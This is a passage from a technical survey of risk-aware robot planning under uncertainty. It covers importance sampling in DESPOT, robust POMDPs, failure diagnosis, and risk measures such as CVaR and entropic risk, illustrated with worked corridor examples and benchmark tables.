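A common remedy is to draw a fixed share of the new particles from a broad distribution, such as a uniform one over all states. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023) describes this as a way to bring back states that the set no longer covers. But this distorts the belief. If 5% of the particles come from a uniform distribution over "clear" and "drop", the probability of "drop" rises from 1% to about 3.5%, and the corridor's estimated cost rises from 50 to about 170.

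### Drawing dangerous states more often

Importance sampling avoids that distortion. The planner draws states from a distribution $q$ that favours the dangerous ones, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the extra draws:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, c(s_i), \qquad s_i \sim q$$

Here $p$ is the true probability of a state and $c$ is its cost. Suppose the planner draws a drop half the time, although its probability is 0.01. Each drop then has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each clear corridor has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average is still 0.5 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 50. With 200 samples, the estimate's standard error is about 35 under ordinary sampling and about 3.5 under importance sampling. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 100 times as many samples to match that precision.

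Importance sampling doesn't change the objective. In the original corridor, where a fall has a cost of 100, it gives a more reliable estimate of the expected cost, 10, and the robot still enters.

In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma applied a similar idea to the belief. Their filter keeps particles in proportion to a state's probability multiplied by its risk, which is the extra cost the robot can expect if it loses track of that state. They tested it on simulated faults in a planetary rover, such as a jammed wheel or a broken gear. An ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while theirs made almost none with 1,000. They tuned the risk function for this test by hand.

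In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) built IS-DESPOT, a version of DESPOT that uses importance sampling. They showed that the best sampling distribution favours states where the total reward is large in magnitude or varies a lot. To find such states, they ran ordinary DESPOT through 50,000 simulations of each task before the test. Each planner then had one second per step. The table gives average total rewards; higher is better.

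| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymmetricTiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.75 |
| CollisionAvoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.68 |
| PocMan | 294 | 318 | 327 |

The first three tasks contain rare states with severe penalties. RockSample, in which a robot collects valuable rocks, has no such states, and the difference between DESPOT and IS-DESPOT on it is within the margin of error. These results predate the fast planners of 2025 and 2026, so they show the benefit of importance sampling at a fixed number of samples rather than the best scores available today.

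The AsymmetricTiger problem shows how this failure happens. A tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01 and otherwise behind the left-hand one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, but opening the right-hand door when the tiger is there gives −10,000. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. If it hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right falls to about 0.18%. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of about −8, so the agent should not open it yet. But there is a 41% chance that 500 samples from this belief include none with the tiger on the right, in which case opening that door appears to guarantee a reward of 10.

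IS-DESPOT drew the rare state 60% of the time and came close to the best possible score with 32 scenarios. DESPOT did not reach that level with 500 scenarios.

Luo and colleagues also tested both planners on a one-seat self-driving vehicle. In a staged scene, a pedestrian walked towards a shop and then turned abruptly towards a garage, across the vehicle's path. DESPOT had almost no samples in which the pedestrian went to the garage, so it accelerated and later needed an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT held its speed and could slow down in time. In 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, DESPOT collided nearly four times as often as IS-DESPOT, with similar travel times.

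Importance sampling only helps if someone or some earlier computation has identified what is dangerous. For the vehicle, Luo and colleagues chose the events by hand after studying near-collisions. In PocMan, a distribution they designed by hand scored 317, no better than plain DESPOT, while the learned one scored 327. Importance sampling is also harder with long plans, because the weights multiply at every step and a few very large ones can dominate the average.

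*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) replaced the fixed distribution with a neural network that chooses which behaviours of nearby road users to sample more often. The network was trained to make the planner's estimated reward as low as possible, while the planner looked for the best response. When samples are few, this directs them towards the most threatening behaviour, although with unlimited samples it would have no effect because the weights would cancel the network's choices. In 400 simulated drives through unfamiliar traffic, LEADER had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.014 and 0.016 for two versions of DESPOT, and it also travelled further. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the traffic model would still affect it.

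### A belief built on the wrong model

More samples can't reveal a danger that the model leaves out. Suppose the engineer never considered drops, so the belief gives them probability 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of each observation, so the probability stays at 0 however often the sensor reads "gap".

Every criterion computed only from this belief then rates the corridor as safe. Under the belief, entering is certain to have a cost of 0, so the average cost, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, the highest possible cost and the probability of a fall are all 0. A corridor that is safe would produce the same figures, so distinguishing the two requires information from outside the belief, such as a record of past falls or a second model.

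A probability that is too small causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the belief gives the drop a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.1, and a fall costs 100. The expected cost is then 0.01 and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.2, both far below the detour's cost of 15. A 1% limit on the probability of a fall also allows the robot to enter. Planning for the worst possible state would keep the robot out, but it would also keep it out of any corridor where a drop is conceivable.

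Unlike a probability of 0, a probability of 0.0001 can rise with new observations. The scanner from the earlier example reads "gap" seven times as often over a drop as over a clear floor. If its errors are independent, four "gap" readings in a row raise the probability from 0.0001 to about 19%, and the robot takes the detour. Leaving a small probability on states that seem impossible therefore helps, provided that the robot keeps observing before it commits to a route.

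The sensor model can also be wrong. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the observation probabilities can move before a fixed plan does worse than a chosen limit. Allowing larger errors can only make the worst case worse, so their method can search for the largest tolerable error by repeatedly halving an interval. It works on problems with tens of thousands of states.

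The scanning plan is small enough to check by hand. With a 25% chance of a drop, the plan "scan, enter after 'floor', otherwise take the detour" costs 11.25 on average. Suppose every reading probability may be wrong by up to $\delta$. In the worst case, the scanner misses more drops and also raises more false alarms, and the expected cost is

$$11.25 + 32.5\,\delta$$

This reaches 15, the cost of going straight to the detour, at $\delta \approx 0.115$. The plan is worth using if both of the scanner's error rates are 10 points higher than the model assumes, with 40% of drops missed instead of 30% and false alarms 20% of the time instead of 10%, but not if both are 12 points higher.

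Kraske and colleagues make the common assumption that an observation with probability 0 in the original model also has probability 0 in every alternative model. Their test therefore measures errors in known readings but doesn't cover readings that the engineer thought impossible.

### Planning against a set of models

A robust POMDP replaces the single model with a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them:

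$$\min_\pi \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} V^\pi_M(b)$$

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite set of models, for example one from each of several experts who disagree. The models may differ in their transitions, observations and rewards, and the robot needs one policy that works acceptably under all of them. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) instead allows a continuous range of transition probabilities, from which an imagined opponent chooses at each step.

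Suppose one expert puts the probability of a drop at 5% and another at 20%. If a fall has a cost of 100, the corridor's expected cost is 5 under the first estimate and 20 under the second. The robust robot plans for 20 and takes the detour. If the 5% estimate is right, the detour adds 10 to the expected cost of each trip.

A robust planner still averages costs within each model. If both experts give the drop a 10% probability, the worst-case expected cost is 10 and the robot enters. Robust planning protects against uncertainty about the probability, but it adds no extra penalty for a known 10% chance of a fall.

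The protection also depends on which models the set contains. If every model in it gives the drop a probability of 0, the robust plan ignores the drop too. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a set that contains every model obtained from the original by moving at most a share $\rho$ of the probability after any action. This set can include outcomes missing from the original model. The paper's planner, Robust Sparse Sampling, draws next states from the original model and treats the best share $\rho$ of them as complete failures. With 50 samples and $\rho = 0.2$, it treats the best ten as failures.

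If the corridor's original model has no drops and a fall costs 100, this method estimates the cost of entering as $100\rho$. When $\rho$ is above 0.15, the robot takes the detour at every corridor, including the safe ones.

Shazman and colleagues tested the planner on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Near the holes, the planning model overstated the chance of moving in the intended direction by $\rho$. The average scores over 1,000 runs were:

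| Size of the model error | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

An ordinary planner with the correct model scored 0.249, so even with the smallest error, robust planning recovered little of the loss. The robust planner also had an advantage in this test, because it was given the size of the error and the places where it occurred. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the unmodelled noise was low and better when it was high.

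Part of the excess caution comes from letting the opponent choose separately for each state and action. Suppose a robot's wheels either always pull left or always pull right, but the engineer doesn't know which. The robust planner plans as if they pull towards whichever hole is nearest. Treating each state and action separately makes the worst case much easier to compute, but Shazman and colleagues name it as a limitation.

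Their planner also only handles problems where the agent sees the true state, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. They leave the extension to POMDPs for future work.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a robot falls, an engineer can use its log to find which fault was responsible. The engineer replays the recorded actions and observations through the same model, using exact Bayes updates if possible and far more particles if not, and then runs a new search from the resulting belief. If the planner now chooses the detour, the original failure came from sampling. Running a longer search from the old particles isn't enough, because they may have stopped representing the drop several steps earlier.

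Luo and colleagues used two versions of this check. For AsymmetricTiger, they compared the planners with an optimal policy they had computed in advance. For the vehicle, they compared the belief about the pedestrian's destination with the share of samples for each destination.

If the replayed robot still enters, the next step is to compare the belief with what happened. Of the corridors where the recalculated belief gave about a 1% chance of a drop, roughly 1% should have had one. If 10% did, the model is wrong. Running the planner in its own simulator gives another check, because the model is correct there by definition. If the robot falls far more often in the building than in the simulator, the model is probably faulty.

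If the probabilities are accurate and the robot still enters the corridor in the replay, then entering has the lower expected cost. More computing power or a better sensor model won't change that decision, so the engineer has to reconsider the costs or the objective.

Raising the cost of a fall is a quicker test, but it gives a less complete answer:

| Change | Correct average favours entering | Samples miss the drop | Model gives the drop probability 0 |
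|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost of a fall | Takes the detour above the break-even cost | Still enters whenever no particle has a drop | Still enters |
| Replay with far more particles | Still enters | Takes the detour | Still enters |
| Compare beliefs with outcomes | They agree | They agree after the replay | They disagree |

In Luo and colleagues' simulated drives, collision rates did not fall much as the penalty was raised, which they took as a sign that DESPOT was missing critical events. When a model gives the drop a probability that is too low but not 0, the error is easier to mistake for a penalty that is set too low. With a belief of 0.0001, the robot does switch to the detour, but only once the penalty for a fall exceeds 150,000.

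A robot can have more than one of these faults, so the engineer should repeat the tests after each repair. Comparing beliefs with outcomes takes a lot of data when the danger is rare. After 1,000 entries without a fall, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. If a fall has a cost of 5,000, the corridor and the detour have the same expected cost at that rate.

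## Tail-risk measures and the total cost of a plan

If the model and the samples are sound and the robot still enters the corridor, an engineer can change what the planner minimises instead of raising the penalty for a fall. A risk measure turns the distribution of a plan's cost into a single number. Expected cost and the worst possible cost are both risk measures, and most alternatives lie between them.

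### Scoring the corridor

Value at risk (VaR) at risk level $\alpha$ is the cost at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes begins. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within that fraction. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth of the corridor's outcomes consists of all the falls, which are 10% of outcomes, and another 10% in which the corridor is clear. The CVaR is (0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 50. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR averages every outcome and equals the expected cost of 10. At $\alpha = 0.1$ or below, it averages only falls and equals 100.

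Some papers describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. That works for continuous distributions but not for the corridor. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the VaR is 0, and every outcome costs at least 0, so this rule would give 10 instead of 50. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 handles both cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_w \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\big] \Big\}$$

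Here $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the corridor with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $w$ between 0 and 100, the expression in brackets is $w + 5 \times 0.1 \times (100 - w)$, or $50 + 0.5w$. It is smallest at $w = 0$, where it equals 50. Setting $w$ to the VaR always minimizes the expression. The formula is useful for planning because only an ordinary expectation remains once $w$ is fixed.

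Entropic risk applies an exponential curve to the cost, takes the average and converts the result back into a cost:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, this is close to the expected cost, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst case. The table gives each measure for the original corridor and for one with a 5% chance of a drop. The detour has a value of 15 under every measure.

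| Measure | 10% chance of a drop | 5% chance of a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 5 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 or 100 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 |

The original corridor's VaR depends on the definition used, because the falls make up exactly the worst 10% of outcomes and published definitions treat this boundary differently. The definition Pariente and Indelman use gives 100, while the one in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives 0.

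With a 5% hazard, both definitions give a VaR of 0, so the robot enters. The VaR would still be 0 if a fall cost a million, but the expected cost would be 50,000, and a planner that minimizes expected cost would take the detour. Minimizing VaR can therefore be less cautious than minimizing expected cost. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example at $\alpha = 0.3$. One option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion with the same probabilities. The VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimizes VaR would choose the second.

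### The case for coherent measures

Majumdar and Pavone propose rules that any sensible risk measure for robots should meet. They imagine a certification agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs that the robot may cause. The risk is the size of the deposit. Four of their rules define a coherent risk measure, a concept from finance:

- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit must be at least as large.
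- **Translation invariance.** A certain extra charge of 10 raises the deposit by 10.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

They add that combining two costs that always rise and fall together should not reduce the total deposit through diversification, and that costs with the same distribution should require the same deposit.

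VaR is not subadditive, so the VaR of a combined cost can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. If two robots each have an independent 6% chance of a fall that costs 100, each has a VaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.1$. But the chance of at least one fall is 11.6%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. CVaR is subadditive, and here it is 60 for each robot and about 104 for the pair. Banking regulators on the Basel Committee switched from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

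Another popular measure, the mean plus the variance, violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations with one that costs 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The first never costs more, but it gets a worse score, 3.75 compared with 3.44, because its costs vary more.

Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, so multiplying all costs by the same positive number can change its ranking of plans. With costs in euros and $\beta = 0.005$, the corridor scores 12.6 and the robot enters. With costs in cents and the same $\beta$, the corridor scores about 9,540 and the detour 1,500, so the robot takes the detour. Dividing $\beta$ by 100 when switching to cents restores the original choice. But an owner who can afford to lose 100 euros but not 10,000 may want the robot to choose differently when the stakes really are 100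 times as high. CVaR can't represent that preference, because multiplying all costs by 100 never changes its ranking.

Expected cost meets all six rules, so the rules count against VaR and the mean-variance measure but give no reason to stop averaging. Majumdar and Pavone make a separate argument against averaging. They doubt that passengers would be happy to hear that a car doesn't crash on average, and they warn that adjusting costs to make a robot more careful can turn into "cost function hacking". A defender of expected utility can again reply that the planner's penalty for a crash is too low.

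Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do these tasks separately, so comparing their joint risk with two separate deposits has no clear meaning.

### CVaR as a higher price

CVaR also equals the highest expected cost that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary can multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. An outcome with probability 0 therefore stays impossible. In the corridor at $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary multiplies the chance of a drop by 5, to 0.5, which again gives a CVaR of 50. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the drop becomes certain.

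*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this result to plans with many steps, for agents that see the true state. The adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any path can be at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that allows a tenfold increase at one step or about a 3.2-fold increase at each of two. Minimising CVaR therefore also guards against modelling errors within this limit.

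For a single hazard, the adversary's multiplier acts as a price increase. Suppose a plan costs $C$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is no greater than $\alpha$. The worst fraction $\alpha$ then contains all the losses, and outcomes with no cost fill the rest:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{p\,C + (\alpha - p)\cdot 0}{\alpha} = p \cdot \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

This equals the expected cost when a loss costs $C/\alpha$ instead of $C$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a fall that costs 100, the robot behaves as if a fall cost 1,000. Under either objective, it enters only if the chance of a drop is below 1.5%. When $p$ exceeds $\alpha$, the CVaR stays at $C$ while the expected cost with the scaled loss keeps rising, but this difference can change the choice only if the detour costs more than a fall.

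The result supports much of the case for raising the penalty instead. When the robot compares one hazard with a sure alternative that costs less than a fall, CVaR makes the same choices as an average with a higher penalty. Choosing $\alpha$ is also no easier than choosing the penalty, since an owner who picks 0.1 is in effect treating a fall as ten times as bad as its stated cost.

CVaR is also an average within the tail. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a 10% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 both have a CVaR of 100, while a fixed charge of 10 has a CVaR of 10. The planner therefore chooses the fixed charge over either gamble but ranks the two gambles equally. Only a smaller $\alpha$ separates them; at 0.01, their CVaRs are 100 and 1,000.

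CVaR is no longer equivalent to repricing when a plan has several uncertain costs, because the multiplier applies to whatever is in the tail. Suppose that crossing a clear corridor also takes time worth 60. With a 10% chance of a drop, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100 with or without this delay, since falls fill the whole tail, while the expected cost rises from 10 to 64. In a plan with no other costs, CVaR would count a delay that happens 5% of the time at ten times its price, so no fixed list of prices matches both cases.

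An engineer who also wants the robot to save time can combine expected cost and CVaR. An equal mix scores the two versions of the corridor at 55 and 82. Such mixtures cover a wide class of measures. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure that meets all six of their rules is a weighted average of CVaRs at different risk levels.

### Costs that the robot incurs and costs averaged over the belief

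Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total cost of the whole plan:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose a robot goes through 50 corridors in a shift. Each corridor has an independent 1% chance of a fall that costs 100, and the robot continues after each fall. The expected total cost is 50. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the static CVaR is about 205, because the robot falls about twice on average in the worst tenth of shifts. Adding up the CVaRs of the separate corridors would give 500. Static CVaR is lower because it is computed on the total cost, so corridors without a fall can offset those with one.

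In this formula, $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the cost in the true state, which the robot may not know. Some POMDP papers use a different total. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) averages each step's cost over the belief, then applies CVaR to the sum. The corridor's total cost is then exactly 10, with no uncertainty, so its CVaR is 10 at every risk level and the robot enters however risk-averse its owner is.

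The scan example shows what the averaged version leaves out. Before the scan, the chance of a drop is 25%.

| Plan | Expected cost | CVaR of averaged costs, α = 0.1 | CVaR of realised costs, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter without scanning | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Scan, enter only after "floor" | 11.25 | 15 | 78.75 |
| Take the detour | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With averaged costs, the scanning plan costs 10 after a "floor" reading and 15 after a "gap" reading. The worst tenth consists entirely of runs with "gap" readings, so the plan ties with the detour. With realised costs, the worst tenth consists of the 7.5% of runs in which the robot falls and another 2.5% in which it takes the detour. The averaged version accounts for the risk of a "gap" reading but not for the risk that the floor is missing after a "floor" reading.

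Averaging can also add risk where there is none. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 100 at one of two gates, each equally likely, and learns which one only after passing the first. Its total cost is always 100. With averaging, the first gate counts as 50 and the second as either 0 or 100, so the total is either 50 or 150.

### A plan that the robot later abandons

Static CVaR can also make a robot reverse its choice when it replans, as the 5% limit on falls did in the door example. Suppose the robot's usual route is open 90% of the time and costs nothing. The other 10% of the time, the robot reaches a blocked junction and must choose between a detour, which costs 50, and a dark corridor, where it has a 40% chance of a fall that costs 100.

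Before setting out, the robot compares two plans for a blocked route. If it plans to take the long way, every outcome in the worst tenth costs 50, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 50. If it plans to take the corridor, it falls in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of trips, so the CVaR is 0.04 × 100 / 0.1 = 40. It therefore plans to take the corridor. But if it reaches the junction and recalculates with $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance of a fall is 40%, which is larger than the 10% tail. The corridor's CVaR is now 100, compared with 50 for the long way, so the robot takes the long way.

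| Measure | Long way, before leaving | Corridor, before leaving | Long way, at the junction | Corridor, at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 4 | 50 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 50 | 52.3 |

Both times, the corridor has the lower expected cost and the long way has the lower entropic risk. Only the CVaR ranking changes, although the robot has learned nothing about the corridor.

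The reversal can leave the robot worse off by its own standard. Suppose that before leaving, it could also have chosen a route with a guaranteed cost of 45. It rejects that route because its plan scores 40. It then abandons the plan at the junction and ends up with behaviour that scored 50 at the start.

Before departure, the adversary uses its full tenfold multiplier to make the blocked junction certain, leaving none to apply in the corridor. The problem arises because restarting the calculation at the junction with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the adversary another tenfold multiplier.

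This kind of reversal is called time inconsistency. Majumdar and Pavone call a risk measure time-consistent if an option must be no riskier than another now whenever the two have the same cost until the next step and the first is no riskier in every situation that could arise then. They recommend measures built up one step at a time, such as CVaR reapplied at every future step, but admit that these are harder to interpret than a measure of the total cost.

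### Keeping track of the cost so far

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, found a way to optimise static CVaR without reversals when the agent sees the true state. Their method fixes the threshold $w$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The planner then minimises the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds $w$. This is an ordinary expected-cost problem if the robot remembers how much of the threshold remains. After a cost $c$, the remaining threshold is

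$$w' = \frac{w - c}{\gamma}$$

With no discounting, a threshold of 60 drops to 35 after a cost of 25. The planner solves the problem for different starting thresholds $w$, adds each $w$ to $1/\alpha$ times the expected excess over it, and picks the threshold with the lowest total.

In the junction example, the best threshold is 0, which gives 0 + 10 × 4 = 40. The robot has incurred no cost when it reaches the junction, so its threshold is still 0. The expected excess over this threshold is 40 for the corridor and 50 for the long way, so the robot takes the corridor as planned. Bäuerle and Ott conclude that plans reverse when the decision maker holds $\alpha$ fixed, but not when the decision maker sets the threshold at the start and subtracts costs from it as they occur.

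This also makes the robot's caution depend on the cost it has already accumulated. Suppose it faces the original corridor and detour. If it is 60 below the threshold, the detour adds no excess and the corridor adds an expected excess of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the robot takes the detour. If it is already at the threshold, the detour adds 15 and the corridor adds an expected 10, so it takes the corridor. Both choices are optimal for the stated objective, but an engineer may not want a robot that takes more risks after it has accumulated a high cost.

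The extra variable is continuous, so exact solutions require a lot of computation. Adding it is still a standard technique, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds the accumulated cost to the state. Some memory of the past is hard to avoid because the best CVaR policies generally depend on history, as *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) notes in its work on route planning for planetary robots.

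In a POMDP, the robot may not know its total cost so far. If it observes each cost, it also learns about the state, since a cost of 0 in the corridor means there was no drop. If costs are hidden, it needs a joint belief over the state and the total cost so far. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, use such a joint distribution to minimise a nonlinear function of the total cost. A particle-based planner could approximate this distribution by storing each particle's accumulated cost alongside its state.

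Entropic risk makes past costs much easier to handle because it uses an exponential. Since $e^{\beta(c+X)} = e^{\beta c} e^{\beta X}$, a known past cost $c$ multiplies every option's score by the same factor and can't affect the choice. A hidden past cost only changes the weight of each state, so the robot can keep one number per state instead of a full distribution over costs.

In *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2016) maximise the probability that the total cost stays within a limit, which is another objective that depends on the cost so far. They treat observed and hidden costs separately. Their search algorithm was faster than earlier methods on two artificial problems and on a taxi problem built from real data.

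With a limit of 20, the detour always succeeds and the corridor succeeds 90% of the time, so the robot takes the detour. With a limit of 10, the detour always fails, so the robot enters the corridor. Like VaR, this objective ignores how far the cost exceeds the limit, so a robot that has already exceeded it has no further reason to avoid a fall.

### Keeping track of the risk level

Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead of the cost. When the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by $\xi$, the risk level in that state becomes $\alpha\xi$. At the blocked junction, the risk level rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 10 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the expected cost, so the robot compares expected costs of 40 and 50 and keeps to its plan.

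A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to discretize than an unbounded cost. Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on this idea and claimed that it finds the best policy for every starting risk level at once. It handled grid maps with thousands of states, and many later papers adopted it.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the claim is false, however fine the grid. Their counterexample uses rewards, so higher is better, and sets $\alpha = 0.5$. An agent starts in one of two states with equal probability:

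- In state 1, it can take a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and earns 100 otherwise.
- In state 2, it always earns 10.

With the safe action, every outcome in the worst half earns 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of losses of 50, with probability 0.2, and earnings of 10, which make up the remaining 0.3, so the average is (−50 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3) / 0.5 = −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm outputs 4.

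The error arises because the algorithm reverses the order of moves. A real agent commits to a policy before the adversary picks the worst probabilities for it, but in the algorithm the agent chooses its action after seeing how much weight the adversary has put on state 1. If that weight is below 0.6, the safe action earns more than 4, and if it is above 0.6, the risky action does. At exactly 0.6, both earn 4. An agent that could see the weight would therefore never get less than 4, but a real agent cannot see it.

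The method still works for calculating the CVaR of a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. Their result affects several published algorithms, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles, but not methods that track the accumulated cost.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) constructed a problem in which no single policy on this enlarged state space is optimal for all starting risk levels. Even a better algorithm therefore couldn't find such a policy for every problem. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

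### Tree searches for CVaR and entropic risk

Estimating a tail takes many samples. With $\alpha = 0.01$, only about 2 of 200 simulated totals fall in the tail. Pariente and Indelman's work on policy evaluation includes an upper bound on the CVaR. At 95% confidence, this bound doesn't drop below the highest possible cost until the planner has about 150 samples for $\alpha = 0.1$, or 15,000 for $\alpha = 0.01$. If 50 of 1,000 samples end in a fall that costs 100, the estimated CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 50, but the upper bound is still about 89.

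Pariente and Indelman mainly aim to save computation by evaluating plans in a faster model instead of the full one. They add up the differences between the two models' belief transitions along a plan and use the sum to bound the CVaR in the full model. The planner can then discard actions that the bounds rule out. But the upper bound becomes useless once the sum reaches $\alpha$, so for a ten-step plan with $\alpha = 0.05$, the average difference per step has to stay below 0.005.

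*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) presents a search that maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate total cost below a ceiling. Its $\alpha$ is defined the opposite way, so 0.9 refers to the worst 10%. A penalty in the selection rule grows when the estimated CVaR is above the ceiling and shrinks when it is below. A second version raises each CVaR estimate by an amount that falls with the square root of the number of visits, which guards against underestimates at rarely visited nodes.

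Their safety guarantee requires a lot of simulation. Suppose there is one cost, between 0 and 1 per step, and the engineer wants the CVaR of the worst 10% to exceed the ceiling by no more than 0.1, with 95% confidence. Every internal node then needs about 148,000 visits by their formula. An online planner with one second per decision is unlikely to reach that count beyond the first few nodes, so in practice it would run without the guarantee.

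Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the average cost at each action with an estimate of its entropic risk. They don't need to track past costs, because entropic risk has a recursion much like the one for expected cost:

$$V_h(s) = \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^h}\big(c_h(s,a) + \gamma V_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

The search provably converges to the best policy. With discounting, the risk parameter shrinks with depth, falling to about a fifth of its starting value after 30 steps at a discount of 0.95. The proven error bound contains a factor of $e^{2\beta R}$ when costs lie between $-R$ and $R$. With $R = 100$, this factor is about 7 for $\beta = 0.01$ but about 485 million for $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee is of little use for a very risk-averse robot.

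Both tree searches assume that the agent sees the true state, as do several of the methods they build on:

| Work | Objective | Does the agent see the true state? |
|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Ott | CVaR of the total cost | Yes |
| Chow and colleagues | CVaR of the total cost | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Expected reward with a limit on CVaR | Yes |
| Santos and colleagues | Entropic risk of the total cost | Yes |
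| Bäuerle and Rieder | A curved function of the total cost | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Probability that the total cost stays within a limit | No |
| Pariente and Indelman | CVaR of belief-averaged costs | No |

An engineer could adapt either tree search to a POMDP by treating each belief as a state. But if the cost of a belief is the expected cost over its possible states, the corridor again costs exactly 10, and neither CVaR nor entropic risk reflects the danger of the drop. To account for that danger, each simulation has to follow one sampled state and add up its costs, as POMCP's simulations already do.

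## Conditional value at risk applied at every future step

A robot that minimises static CVaR has to keep a record of its past costs or its remaining risk level, or it may abandon its plan when it searches again. Iterated CVaR (ICVaR) needs no such record, because it applies CVaR afresh at every future step, to the values of the beliefs that the robot might hold next:

$$Q(b,a) = c(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b^{a,o})\big], \qquad V(b) = \min_a Q(b,a)$$

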